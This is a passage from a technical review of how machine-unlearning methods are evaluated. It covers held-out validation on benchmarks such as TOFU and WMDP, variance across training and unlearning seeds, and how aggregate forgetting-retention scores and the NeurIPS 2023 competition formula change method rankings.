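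With Thaker and colleagues' classifier, MMLU accuracy was 1.6 points lower on the held-out half than on the full set. If they divided MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions evenly, accuracy on the training half must have been about 57.3%, or 3.2 points higher than on the held-out half. The standard error of that gap is about 0.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier probably blocked harmless questions more often when it had not seen them before.

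Validation on unseen questions of the same type can still miss a lot of damage. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology text used for unlearning. The right answer was still there, and the original Zephyr model generally did better on the modified questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy across MMLU fell by 28 points, to near chance. No split of the ordinary MMLU questions would have revealed this, because those questions rarely place hazardous terms beside harmless ones.

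Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, found hidden damage by using retain measures they had not used for tuning. JensUn, tuned on TOFU with an eight-billion-parameter Llama, had one of the best balances of forgetting and retention on TOFU's own questions, and it lowered MMLU accuracy only from 66.6% to 65.3%. But the unlearned model's responses to ordinary instructions became very repetitive, and a measure of their variety fell from 546 to 236. When a judge compared these responses with the original model's, JensUn's win rate was 11%, where 50% would mean no change. JensUn did not cause such a collapse on RWKU with a different model.

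### Ways to hold data out

A held-out test reveals only the kind of overfitting that differs between the tuning data and the test data.

| What differs between tuning and reporting | What a worse result would reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of the questions | Luck in picking the winner | Shortcuts in the prompt format, and questions that share a source |
| Subtopics or source documents | Forgetting limited to the tuned material | Shortcuts in the prompt format |
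| Wording or question format | Suppression of one way of asking | Knowledge outside the facts tested |
| The metric | Remaining knowledge or damage that the tuning score ignores | Fitting to the questions, if both metrics use the same ones |
| The benchmark or the model | Settings that work in only one place | Whether the method is poor or just needs retuning |

Random splits are the easiest to make but the weakest test of generality. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a random split puts most authors on both sides. A method that has suppressed an author's name will do well on both. Splitting by author avoids this. Splitting by source document would do the same for WMDP-Bio, but its sources are unpublished. Researchers without the sources could still split by subtopic, but some subtopics are harder than others, so a difference in scores between the two parts might not mean overfitting.

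Thaker and colleagues recommend several question formats in every test set, plus a held-out set in formats that developers have not seen. This design would have exposed ECO. Format also matters for methods that change the weights. Thaker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books through sentence completion still answered multiple-choice questions about them correctly.

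A practical advantage of tuning on one metric and reporting another is that the tuning metric can take little compute. Yüce and colleagues did this to test ATWU, a method that learns which words of a forget example carry the information and applies the forget loss mainly to those words. They tuned every method with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, and started each search from the method's recommended configuration.

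Their tuning score on TOFU was the gap in extraction strength between the retain and forget questions. To measure extraction strength, they give the model a question and the first k tokens of an answer that is T tokens long, and find the smallest k from which the model completes the answer exactly:

extraction strength = 1 − k / T

A model that recites the whole answer unprompted scores 1. On RWKU they used a similar gap based on word overlap.

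The reported results use several rephrasings of each forget question, sometimes with retained question-answer pairs placed in front, and a language model judges the answers. Each fact is scored on the attempt that recovers it most successfully. The final score is the percentage fall in the judged forget score minus the percentage fall in the judged retain score, with a minimum of zero.

The tuning score and the judged score can disagree badly. On the one-billion-parameter Llama, the competing method FUNDIAL, which concentrates its forgetting on nouns, had almost the same extraction-strength gap as ATWU (0.712 against 0.717), but its judged score was 35.4 against ATWU's 78.1. Extraction strength requires an exact match, so a model that gets only the last token of an answer wrong scores 0, the same as one that retains none of the answer. Across all eight methods in that comparison, the rank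 correlation between the two scores is only 0.55, or 0.86 without FUNDIAL.

A tuning metric that ranks methods this loosely may also pick the wrong configuration within a method. FUNDIAL might have had a configuration with a slightly worse extraction-strength gap and a much better judged score. Tuning on a metric other than the reported one does keep the reported score free of selection bias, as long as the judge's ratings don't also decide among the finalists. Here the judged evaluation used new wordings of the same facts, which suits TOFU because those facts are all the model must forget. On WMDP, the same design would still use the same underlying questions.

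Equal tuning also changed the ranking of older methods. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama, RMU's judged score was 85.9, against 91.7 for ATWU and 62.8 for SimNPO. Yüce and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier papers and attribute the difference to those papers' limited tuning of baselines.

Reporting on a second benchmark is the most demanding design, and its failures are the hardest to interpret, as with EvoMU's poor transfer from TOFU to MUSE. Transfer between models is also hard to interpret. When Ożóg and colleagues gave a model the instructions that MUTE had found for a different model, it named the brand more often than with its own instructions in 11 of 12 pairings, by 2.8 percentage points on average. This shows that the search adapts to each model, but not that MUTE's results on the original models are inflated, because those came from unseen prompts.

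### What a split costs

Splitting a benchmark leaves fewer questions for the reported result. At 30% accuracy, halving the benchmark raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.8 points on WMDP-Bio and from 2.3 to 3.2 points on WMDP-Chem. On WMDP-Bio, the smallest gap between two methods that a comparison would detect at least 80% of the time rises from about 5.1 to 7.2 points.

The choice also gets worse, because the candidates are ranked on fewer questions. The next table assumes 27 configurations whose true accuracies have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 2 points, with independent errors. The gain is how many percentage points the chosen configuration's true accuracy is below the average. A perfect choice would gain 4.0.

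| Validation questions | Test questions | Standard error of the result | Real gain from the choice | Luck in the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | The same 1,273 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 636 | 637 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 255 | 1,018 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0 |

A small validation set gives a more precise result but leads to a worse model. The even split seems the better compromise here because it loses only 0.4 points of real forgetting.

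Whether a split is worth its cost depends on the size of the search. Suppose that all k configurations are equally good and their errors have correlation ρ. Without a split, the expected squared error of the winner's score, in units of the squared standard error on the full set, is

ρ + (1 − ρ) × (E_k² + V_k)

where E_k is the expected luck defined earlier and V_k is the variance of the lowest of k independent standard normal errors. With an even split it is 2, because half the questions give twice the variance. For 27 configurations, E_k² + V_k is about 4.2, so splitting gives the more accurate result whenever ρ is below about 0.69. For seven configurations it is 2.2, and the split helps only if ρ is below 0.18. The earlier estimate of ρ for models near 30% accuracy was 0.17. By this reckoning, a team that tries 27 settings on WMDP-Bio should hold out questions, while a team that tries seven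 gains almost nothing in accuracy by doing so.

Cross-validation avoids most of the loss. The researcher scores every configuration on all the questions and divides the questions into, say, five parts. The result for each part comes from the configuration that scored best on the other four. Every question then counts once toward the overall result, and no question is used to choose the model that answers it. Methods that don't train on the questions need no extra unlearning runs, because the answers already exist. Methods that do, as EvoMU did on WMDP-Bio, would need a new search for each part. Different parts may also select different configurations, so the result describes the search procedure rather than one model that someone could release.

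The same arithmetic would show how much held-out validation changes published results. Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 model checkpoints, including the unlearned models from their comparison of methods. Anyone could select the best configuration on half of the TOFU forget authors, then compare its score on the other half with that of the configuration that scores best there. A large gap would be surprising, because the argument for tuning on the forget set is strongest for TOFU. The equivalent experiment on WMDP matters more, and it needs saved answers from a grid of WMDP models.

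Splitting a benchmark's questions also makes new results hard to compare with old ones. Thaker and colleagues reported their classifier's scores on all the questions as well as on the held-out half, because they could not evaluate the baselines on that half alone. If papers released each model's answer to every question, later authors could score any subset.

With a fresh set of test questions, researchers could tune on the full benchmark and still get an unbiased result. This is inexpensive for TOFU, because a language model can rephrase the existing questions. For WMDP, researchers would have to pay experts to write more questions, and the new set would stay unseen only until others started tuning on it.

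Validation also uses computing time. Ożóg and colleagues' baseline search covers 12,800 combinations of method, model, brand and setting. This takes 1,600 training runs if one run supplies all eight epoch counts. Each combination yields 160 responses for the judge, about two million in total. Alon and Dar cite the demands of tuning as a reason for running each experiment with three random seeds.

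## How much does a result change when the run is repeated with another seed?

Alon and Dar use three random seeds, and a seed can affect an unlearning experiment at two points. The training seed controls choices such as the original model's starting weights and the order of its data. The unlearning seed controls choices such as the order of the forget data and, for RMU, the random direction u. Repeating only the unlearning run shows how much the result varies for one particular model, but not how well the method would work on another model trained in the same way.

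In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues describe the usual practice as training one model and running unlearning on it three, five or ten times. Some methods are deterministic, so their developers run them once. According to Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, the report on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition had already noted that a valid analysis needs several trained models, although its own experiments used one.

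### Why extra unlearning runs can't replace extra trained models

Suppose that a researcher trains I models with different seeds, runs the unlearning method J times on each, and averages all the scores. Part of each score's deviation comes from the trained model and is the same for all J runs on it. The rest comes from the individual run. If these parts have variances σ²_train and σ²_unlearn, averaging over J runs divides only the second by J. Averaging over I models then divides everything by I:

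variance of the average = (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

With a single trained model, the variance can't fall below σ²_train, however many unlearning runs the researcher adds.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated both variances for image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and CIFAR-20, the same photographs sorted into 20 broader groups. For each dataset, they trained 75 copies of a standard network, ResNet-18, with different seeds, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every copy. The forget score was accuracy on test images of the removed class.

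Bad Teacher, one of the methods, trains the classifier to imitate an incompetent network on the forget images. When Bad Teacher removed a whole class, its forget accuracy had a training variance of 2.212 and an unlearning variance of 1.659, both in squared percentage points. The formula gives the following results for two ways of producing ten scores, and for infinitely many runs on one model.

| Design | Variance of the average | Standard error | 95% interval |
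|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trained model, 10 unlearning runs | 2.38 | 1.54 points | ±3.0 points |
| 10 trained models, 1 unlearning run each | 0.39 | 0.62 | ±1.2 |
| 1 trained model, unlimited unlearning runs | 2.21 | 1.49 | ±2.9 |

A researcher with one trained model would report an interval of about ±0.8 instead of ±3.0. The ten scores would differ only through the unlearning seed, so their standard error would be about √(1.659/10), or 0.41 points. The ±0.8 interval is almost four times too narrow for a claim about the method in general.

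Ten trained models also cost more than one, so a comparison at equal cost is fairer. Training one classifier took about 973 seconds, and unlearning and evaluating it took roughly 183. In the time needed for ten models with one run each, a researcher could instead run unlearning 57 times on one model, which would leave a variance of 2.24. Eight models with two runs each would leave 0.38, almost the same as ten with one. The best number of runs per model is about

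J = √( (σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning) )

which is 2 here. The exact split hardly matters once there are several trained models.

### How many seeds a precise result needs

Lanyon and colleagues also computed how many seeds would give a 95% interval of ±1 point. The variances and seed counts below are averages over the classes they removed. In the "part of a group" rows, the classifier has to forget one of the original 100 classes while keeping the rest of its broader group.

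| Removed | Method | σ²_train | σ²_unlearn | Trained models | Runs on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 12 | 4 |
| Whole class | UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 184 | 3 |
| Whole class | Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole class | SSD, corrected | 455.2 | 0 | 1,749 | 1 |
| Part of a group | Bad Teacher | 7.6 | 12.0 | 43 | 4 |
| Part of a group | UNSIR | 32.2 | 27.7 | 160 | 3 |
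| Part of a group | Random Labels | 7.2 | 43.4 | 56 | 5 |
| Part of a group | SSD, corrected | 295.1 | 0 | 1,134 | 1 |

Training 1,749 classifiers to measure one method is impractical, so for the unstable methods the more useful finding is how much their results vary. A training variance of 455 is a standard deviation of 21 points. Two researchers who ran the same code on their own trained copies of the same network could easily report forget accuracies 20 or 30 points apart.

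The extreme SSD figures may be partly avoidable. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget images than for the others. The published code averaged over batches of images before squaring, so its result depended on how the unlearning seed shuffled the images. Lanyon and colleagues corrected this and made the method deterministic, but they kept the old hyperparameters and say one still needs tuning. With the original code, the training variance of the forget accuracy for whole classes was only 0.1, so a poorly tuned hyperparameter could explain much of the rise.

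They also warn that the seed counts rest on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, and that the estimates apply only to the cases they tested. The values behind the averages differ widely between classes. Bad Teacher's average of 2.212 has a standard deviation of 2.926 across the ten whole-class cases. Retain accuracy was much steadier for most methods, and one trained model was enough for Bad Teacher, UNSIR and Random Labels when they removed a whole class.

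The training seed was not always the larger source of variance. When Random Labels removed part of a group, the unlearning seed contributed six times as much. The usual practice is still not justified, because for a fixed number of unlearned models, spreading the runs over more trained models reduces the variance unless σ²_train is zero.

### Training seeds in language models

In a small test, Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with five training seeds, then made each copy forget 1% of the authors, with one unlearning run per copy. For some methods, including gradient ascent, results from different seeds spanned nearly the whole range of possible outcomes on both model utility and forget quality.

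The test is too small to show how much of that spread is due to training. Each model was unlearned only once, so the spread combines σ²_train and σ²_unlearn, and the scores appear only in a plot. Forget quality also exaggerates small changes on a task with only 40 questions, though that can't explain the wide spread in model utility. The five models shared the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the fine-tuning on invented authors, the last and smallest part of training.

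Cost is a weak excuse for using one seed here. Fine-tuning the model took roughly ten minutes, about as long as training a ResNet-18.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, offer a reason why differences in training could have such large effects. They studied models that learned the same datasets in different orders, and began with linear regression, where the effect can be worked out exactly. Let X hold the k forget examples, y their answers and η the step size. Each step of gradient ascent changes the weights θ by

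θ ← θ + (2η/k) × Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Now apply this to two models with different starting weights. The answers y are the same for both, so they cancel on subtraction, and the gap between the two sets of weights evolves as

gap ← gap + (2η/k) × XᵀX × gap

Wherever the forget examples affect the predictions, each step multiplies the gap between the two models by a factor greater than 1. If the gap grows by 5% a step, it is 131 times as large after 100 steps. Yu and colleagues prove that the two models' predictions on new data eventually diverge exponentially, so the models can't both stay close to a single retrained model.

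In their proof, the gap comes from the order of training, but the subtraction works for any two starting points, so two training seeds that leave slightly different weights would diverge in the same way. Real language models aren't linear, so this is only a plausible explanation for the wide spread in gradient ascent's results in the TOFU test.

Their experiments show that order matters in real models too. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, one after another, and varied only the position of the safety data, which taught the models to refuse. They then unlearned the safety data for one epoch. The next table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals, where a larger number means more forgetting.

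| Position of the safety data in training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Models forgot least when the safety data came last, immediately before unlearning, and the largest Qwen model became more likely to refuse. If order had no effect, the last position would show the least forgetting in all five models about once in a thousand times. This pattern held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, which also included NPO and SimNPO. The differences among the first three positions are less regular, and some of them could be ordinary variation between runs because there is only one figure per combination. The loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems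 also differed by more than 20% between orders.

These results cover methods that use only the forget data. Adding a retain term, as GradDiff and RMU do, might keep the models from diverging, and Yu and colleagues exclude such methods from their claim.

The finding also bears on how far TOFU results apply to other benchmarks. A TOFU model learns about the invented authors in the last stage of its training, whereas a model learns most of its virology during pretraining. If recently learned data is harder to unlearn, the same settings could remove too little knowledge on TOFU and do too much damage to the model on a virology benchmark.

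### Recent papers that find little variation

Some 2026 papers repeat their runs and find that the results barely change. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) proposes CLReg, an extra loss term that pushes the model's internal representations of forget data away from those of retain data. The main tables report single runs because, Tang and Khanna say, unlearning language models is resource-intensive. They repeated one comparison with three seeds, using SimNPO on TOFU with a three-billion-parameter Llama. Their overall score ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

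| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.691 | 0.690 | 0.002 |
| SimNPO with CLReg | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.005 |
| Gain | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.003 |

Tang and Khanna describe the gain as about thirty times the standard deviation across seeds. That standard deviation is estimated from only three runs, so the true value could be up to six times the measured value. A t-distribution interval, which allows for this uncertainty, still puts the gain between about 0.093 and 0.107, so variation between unlearning seeds doesn't explain it.

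The same three runs give less conclusive evidence about relearning, which is how far the forgotten answers came back during further fine-tuning on 40 of the forget examples. On a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery), CLReg lowered relearning by 0.069, 0.134 and 0.100. The corresponding interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

Tang and Khanna call these training seeds, but every run in this part of their work starts from publicly released checkpoints, so the seeds seem to have changed only the unlearning run. The small spread would then be an estimate of σ²_unlearn alone.

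Their other results suggest that scores vary more when more than the seed changes. In the main table, the same comparison starts from different weights, and SimNPO scores 0.713 without CLReg and 0.787 with it, a gain of 0.073. In a separate test of how many retain examples CLReg needs, the scores are 0.724 and 0.807, a gain of 0.083. SimNPO alone therefore scored from 0.688 to 0.724, a range many times wider than the spread between seeds. They attribute the main table's difference to the starting checkpoint, but the reason for the difference in the retain-example test is unclear. CLReg helped every time, but ±0.003 understates the uncertainty in the size of its gain.

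Training variation affects a comparison between methods somewhat less if both start from the same models, because a model that is hard to unlearn worsens both scores and much of the effect cancels in the difference. The formula also applies to the difference, with σ²_train now measuring how much the gain varies between trained models. The gains of 0.073 to 0.100 suggest that this variation is smaller than the variation in the scores but not zero.

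The three seeds also give little evidence of whether CLReg's smallest gains are real. Tang and Khanna report that it improved the overall score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. For the main comparisons on TOFU and MUSE, they tuned it over five temperatures, two forms of the loss and two ways of pairing examples, for a total of 20 configurations. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.005, as in the CLReg row above, the best of 20 equally good configurations would score about 0.009 above their average. Three of the 25 gains are smaller than this. One is on WMDP-Cyber, where adding CLReg to the method UNDIAL lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 36.3%. The average gain across all 25 is far too large to come from picking the luckiest configuration.

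Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, studied a language model that fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Their method, EMDU, trains the model to answer forget questions as if both the question and the answer were hidden. They ran every method once, then repeated only EMDU with two more unlearning seeds. They report that EMDU's results varied little between seeds and were clearly better than those of the earlier method, MDU, in every run.

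MDU still had only one run, so its variation across seeds is unknown. On the LLaDA model, MDU would need a very unlucky seed to explain its gap with EMDU, because its retain score, measured by word overlap, was 0.467 and EMDU's was 0.802. On the other model, Dream, seed variation could more easily explain EMDU's lead over its closest competitors. NPO, for example, had a retain score of 0.797 and a forget score of 0.039 there, compared with 0.855 and 0.000 for EMDU.

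The repeated runs also don't fully remove the effect of a lucky selection. Garber and Tirer swept the learning rate and number of epochs for each method and chose the configuration with the largest gap between forgetting and retention. They then ran the chosen EMDU configuration with two more seeds and reported the mean of all three runs. If the first run won partly because of a lucky seed, a third of that luck remains in the mean. Reporting only the new runs would remove it. Tang and Khanna's test probably avoids this problem, since its three runs appear to be separate from the run that selected the configuration. Their CLReg score didn't fall on repetition (0.790, against 0.787 originally).

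Repeating a run with new seeds accounts only for randomness in the run itself. Every run is evaluated on the same questions, so a configuration that happens to suit the benchmark will look good each time.

Garber and Tirer had a practical reason not to vary the training seed. They fine-tuned LLaDA on TOFU for 1,000 epochs, or about 250,000 steps at their batch size of 16, while EMDU's unlearning run took 250 steps. They also couldn't reproduce the published MDU results using MDU's official code and suggested configuration. MDU's developers had released neither their fine-tuned starting models nor the complete code, so differences in either may account for some of the gap.

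Results can also vary a lot between unlearning seeds. One of Yao's three H2DF runs forgot far less than the other two, which had almost identical forget errors. If Yao had run only those two, the method would have looked repeatable.

### When there is only one training run

Researchers usually can't vary the training seed when they study the unlearning of hazardous knowledge. Zephyr's knowledge of biology comes from pretraining, and nobody will repeat pretraining several times to test an unlearning method. So I is 1, and σ²_train can't be estimated from Zephyr alone.

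Whether variation between original models matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to remove virology from its own model only needs to know how the method works on that model. Only the unlearning seed varies, so the variance of the average over J unlearning runs is σ²_unlearn/J. A paper that recommends a method to others is also making a claim about their models, and more runs on Zephyr can't support that claim.

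Even for a claim about Zephyr, several things can vary between runs, and a single seed often controls more than one of them:

- **The order of the data.** This is the cheapest change, and probably the one that most repeated runs make.
- **RMU's direction u.** The choice hardly mattered in Li and colleagues' tests, but it would still be worth drawing several, because one unusual direction could change both the forget score and the damage to neighbouring subjects.
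- **The forget text.** RMU trained on at most 500 batches from a much larger collection, so the papers it used are themselves a sample. Another laboratory would collect different papers. Redrawing the sample for each run would show whether the result depends on them.

The unlearning variance should include all of these if the claim is that the method works on Zephyr with any reasonable choice of text and direction. Changing the data order while keeping the text fixed would give a smaller spread and support only a narrower claim. Extra runs also stop helping much fairly soon. If RMU's accuracy on WMDP-Bio had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, averaging five runs would reduce the standard error from this variation to 0.7 points, well below the 1.3 points from the limited number of questions.

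Base models are the closest substitute for training seeds. Researchers can treat each base model as a separate training run and use the same formula, with I as the number of base models. But Zephyr and Yi-34B also differ in size, data and design, so the spread between their results doesn't cleanly estimate how much a new training seed would change the result. The spread may be a better guide for users, because their models will differ in all these ways.

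RMU needed very different hyperparameters on Zephyr and Yi-34B, which complicates this comparison. If the settings are kept fixed across models, the spread in results mostly measures how badly they transfer. Retuning for each model is closer to what a user would do, and the spread then measures the whole procedure, including the search. With separate settings, RMU reached nearly the same biology accuracy on both models, but two models are too few to say how often it would fail.

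Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest an intermediate option that takes less compute than repeating the pretraining. A researcher could fine-tune one pretrained model several times on harmless data, with different seeds or data orders, and unlearn the hazardous knowledge from each copy. This would capture only part of σ²_train because the pretraining would stay the same, but it would cover the part that varies most in practice, since many developers build their own chat models from the same few base models.

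## What is lost when forgetting and retention are combined into one score?

Even with repeated runs, researchers get at least two numbers, one for forgetting and one for retention, and the method that leads on one often trails on the other. Many papers combine these numbers into an aggregate score to choose the best method. The formula for that score determines how much extra forgetting makes up for a given loss of general ability.

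### Four formulas and two invented models

Suppose a model scores 45% on WMDP-Cyber and 65% on MMLU before unlearning. Chance is 25% on both, so the model is 20 points above chance on hazardous knowledge and 40 points above chance on general knowledge. F is the share of the 20 points that unlearning removes, and R is the share of the 40 points that remains. After unlearning, Model A scores 25% on WMDP-Cyber and 45% on MMLU, so F is 1 and R is 0.5. Model B scores 31% and 53%, so F and R are both 0.7.

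| Formula | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, (F + R) / 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | A |
| Product, F × R | 0.50 | 0.49 | A |
| Harmonic mean, 2FR / (F + R) | 0.67 | 0.70 | B |
| Fall in WMDP minus fall in MMLU | 0 points | 2 points | B |

The formulas rank the models differently because they weight retention differently. To offset a small loss in R, a model needs a gain in F equal to the loss under the arithmetic mean, F/R times the loss under the product, and (F/R)² times the loss under the harmonic mean. For model A, these multiples are 1, 2 and 4. The harmonic mean penalizes imbalance the most, which is why it gives B the higher score.

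With the simple difference, the trade-off between forgetting and retention depends on how much the original model knew. If the hazardous subject had been biology, with a starting accuracy of 65%, the same F and R would have given A a difference of 20 points and B a difference of 16, so A would have scored higher. Yüce and colleagues' judged score is also a difference, but it uses percentage falls, so the starting accuracies matter less.

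Another weakness of the arithmetic mean is that it gives 0.5 to both an untouched model (F = 0, R = 1) and a wrecked one (F = 1, R = 0), not far below the scores of A and B. The product and the harmonic mean give both models 0.

Some papers also rescale the scores before combining them. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) rescales forgetting and utility on WMDP so that the worst method in the table gets 0 and the best gets 1, then takes the geometric mean, √(forgetting × utility). Each method's score therefore depends on which other methods are in the table. For example, if the table contains A, B and the original model, and utility is measured by MMLU alone, A scores 0 because it has the lowest MMLU accuracy, and B wins with 0.53. Adding a broken model that scores 25% on both WMDP and MMLU raises A's score to 0.71 and B's to 0.70, so A wins, although neither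 model has changed.

Multiplying losses can also hide a bad result, because a very small loss can offset a very large one. Losses of 2 and 2 give 4, while losses of 0.1 and 20 give 2. Koh and colleagues multiply −log(forget quality) by lost utility, where a lower product is better, and say that this penalizes a configuration that does badly on either criterion. That holds for a product of gains, where a poor factor pulls the result toward zero, but not for a product of losses. The untouched model loses no utility, so it gets a perfect 0, the same as the retrained model.

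To exclude configurations that barely forgot, Koh and colleagues discard any with −log(forget quality) above 12. This rule excludes nothing on the 1% TOFU task, because even their untouched models score between 1.8 and 2.9. One configuration they selected, a version of gradient ascent that targets only nouns, applied to Llama 2-7B, has the same −log(forget quality) (2.896) and PrivLeak (−100) as the untouched model, so it forgot nothing on these two measures. Its model utility happened to rise by 0.3%, so its product is −0.81, which is better than the retrained model's 0.

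### Eight methods, several rankings

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU and gave each one three scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

- **Memorization** is the harmonic mean of four measures of how much the model still remembers, each subtracted from 1.
- **Privacy** is the harmonic mean of four scores for how closely the model resembles the retrained model under membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data.
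- **Utility** is the harmonic mean of TOFU's model utility and the fluency of the model's answers to forget questions, relative to the original model.

They ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of all three scores, and again by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility alone. The table's last column adds the arithmetic mean of all three, calculated from their rounded scores.

| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of three | Harmonic mean without privacy | Arithmetic mean of three |
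|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 (printed as 0.58) | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
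| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

With privacy included, SimNPO comes first:

3 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00) = 3 / 5.71 = 0.53

and GradDiff comes last:

3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79) = 3 / 335.6 = 0.009

Without the privacy component, GradDiff scores 2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 0.87 and ranks first, while SimNPO drops to sixth. The rank correlation between the orders with and without privacy is about −0.6, so removing one component largely reverses the ranking.

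The retrained model's score without privacy should be

2 / (1/0.31 + 1/0.99) = 0.47

The published table gives 0.58 instead, probably carried over from the ranking with privacy, which has the same figure. A reader who sees 0.58 would conclude that four methods beat the retrained model, when six do. A method can raise a score like this by forgetting more than the retrained model does.

Including privacy ranks the retrained model first again, but under the harmonic mean, the combined score then depends almost entirely on privacy for half of the methods. With a privacy score of 0.003, GradDiff could not have scored above 0.009 even with perfect memorization and utility scores. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO, with privacy scores of 0.06, could not have scored above 0.16, and they scored 0.14 or 0.15. Under the arithmetic mean of the same three scores, GradDiff rises from last place to second.

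SimNPO ranks first, but it leads RMU by only 0.01, and a 0.01 change in its memorization score would move its aggregate score by about 0.009. The published comparison has no error ranges, so the two are best regarded as tied.

Another way to deal with excessive forgetting is to grade memorization by its closeness to the retrained model's score of 0.31. If m is a method's memorization score, the graded score could be the smaller of m/0.31 and 0.31/m. Ranked by the harmonic mean of this score and utility, SimNPO is first at 0.98, UNDIAL is second at 0.82, and GradDiff is seventh at 0.46. Like the privacy score, this score requires a retrained model.

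The tuning search used the mean without privacy, so the GradDiff configuration that ranked last was selected on a different score from the one used to rank it. A milder GradDiff configuration might have done much better. Dorna and colleagues warn that the order of methods can change greatly with the ranking scheme and also depends on the tuning score.

### The NeurIPS competition

Competitions show what happens when many people optimize for a published formula. In the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, 1,121 teams tried to make an image classifier forget some of the people whose photographs it had learned from. The classifier estimated a person's age group from a photograph of their face. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the organisers' formula:

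final score = forgetting × (retain accuracy / retrained model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy / retrained model's test accuracy)

The forgetting score came from attacks on each forget image. The organisers ran the submitted method 512 times, compared the outputs for that image with those of 512 retrained models, and looked for the threshold that best separated the two groups. An attacker makes two kinds of error, mistaking an unlearned model for a retrained one or the reverse. From the two error rates they computed

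ε = the larger of log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) and log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and δ is a small constant. A lower ε means that the models are harder to tell apart. If the best attacker is wrong 30% of the time in both directions, ε is about 0.85. If it is wrong 10% of the time, ε is about 2.2. The organisers divided ε into steps of 0.5 and halved the image's points with each step, so in the second case the image earns an eighth as many points as in the first. The forgetting score is the average over all forget images.

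Because the final score multiplies forgetting by accuracy, a gain in forgetting can offset a large loss of accuracy. If a method lowered ε by 0.5 for every image, its forgetting score would double. Its final score would then stay the same even if its accuracies on the retain and test images both fell to 71% of the retrained model's, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The rules limited running time to roughly a fifth of retraining time, but the formula had no minimum accuracy.

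Sebastian, a leading entry, reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitudes in the convolutional and fully connected layers, then retrained the classifier on the retain images. Triantafillou and colleagues found that it had the best forgetting score of all the methods they compared, but its score also fell the most after the utility adjustment. They thought the large drop was perhaps to be expected after removing so much of the network.

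The product also hides the different forms the damage took. Two entries, Kookmin and Seif, kept high accuracy on the retain images but lost accuracy on unseen ones. An entry called Forget did the opposite. SCRUB, a published method, kept both accuracies high but forgot poorly. Someone who needs the classifier to work on new faces would care which accuracy fell, but a 5% loss on either set lowers the final score equally.

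Several competition entries beat the published methods on the final score. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the entrants had developed their methods against this metric, whereas the published methods may have been designed for other goals. To compensate, they tuned the published methods on the final score. This was generous to those methods, and they say it isn't always practical.

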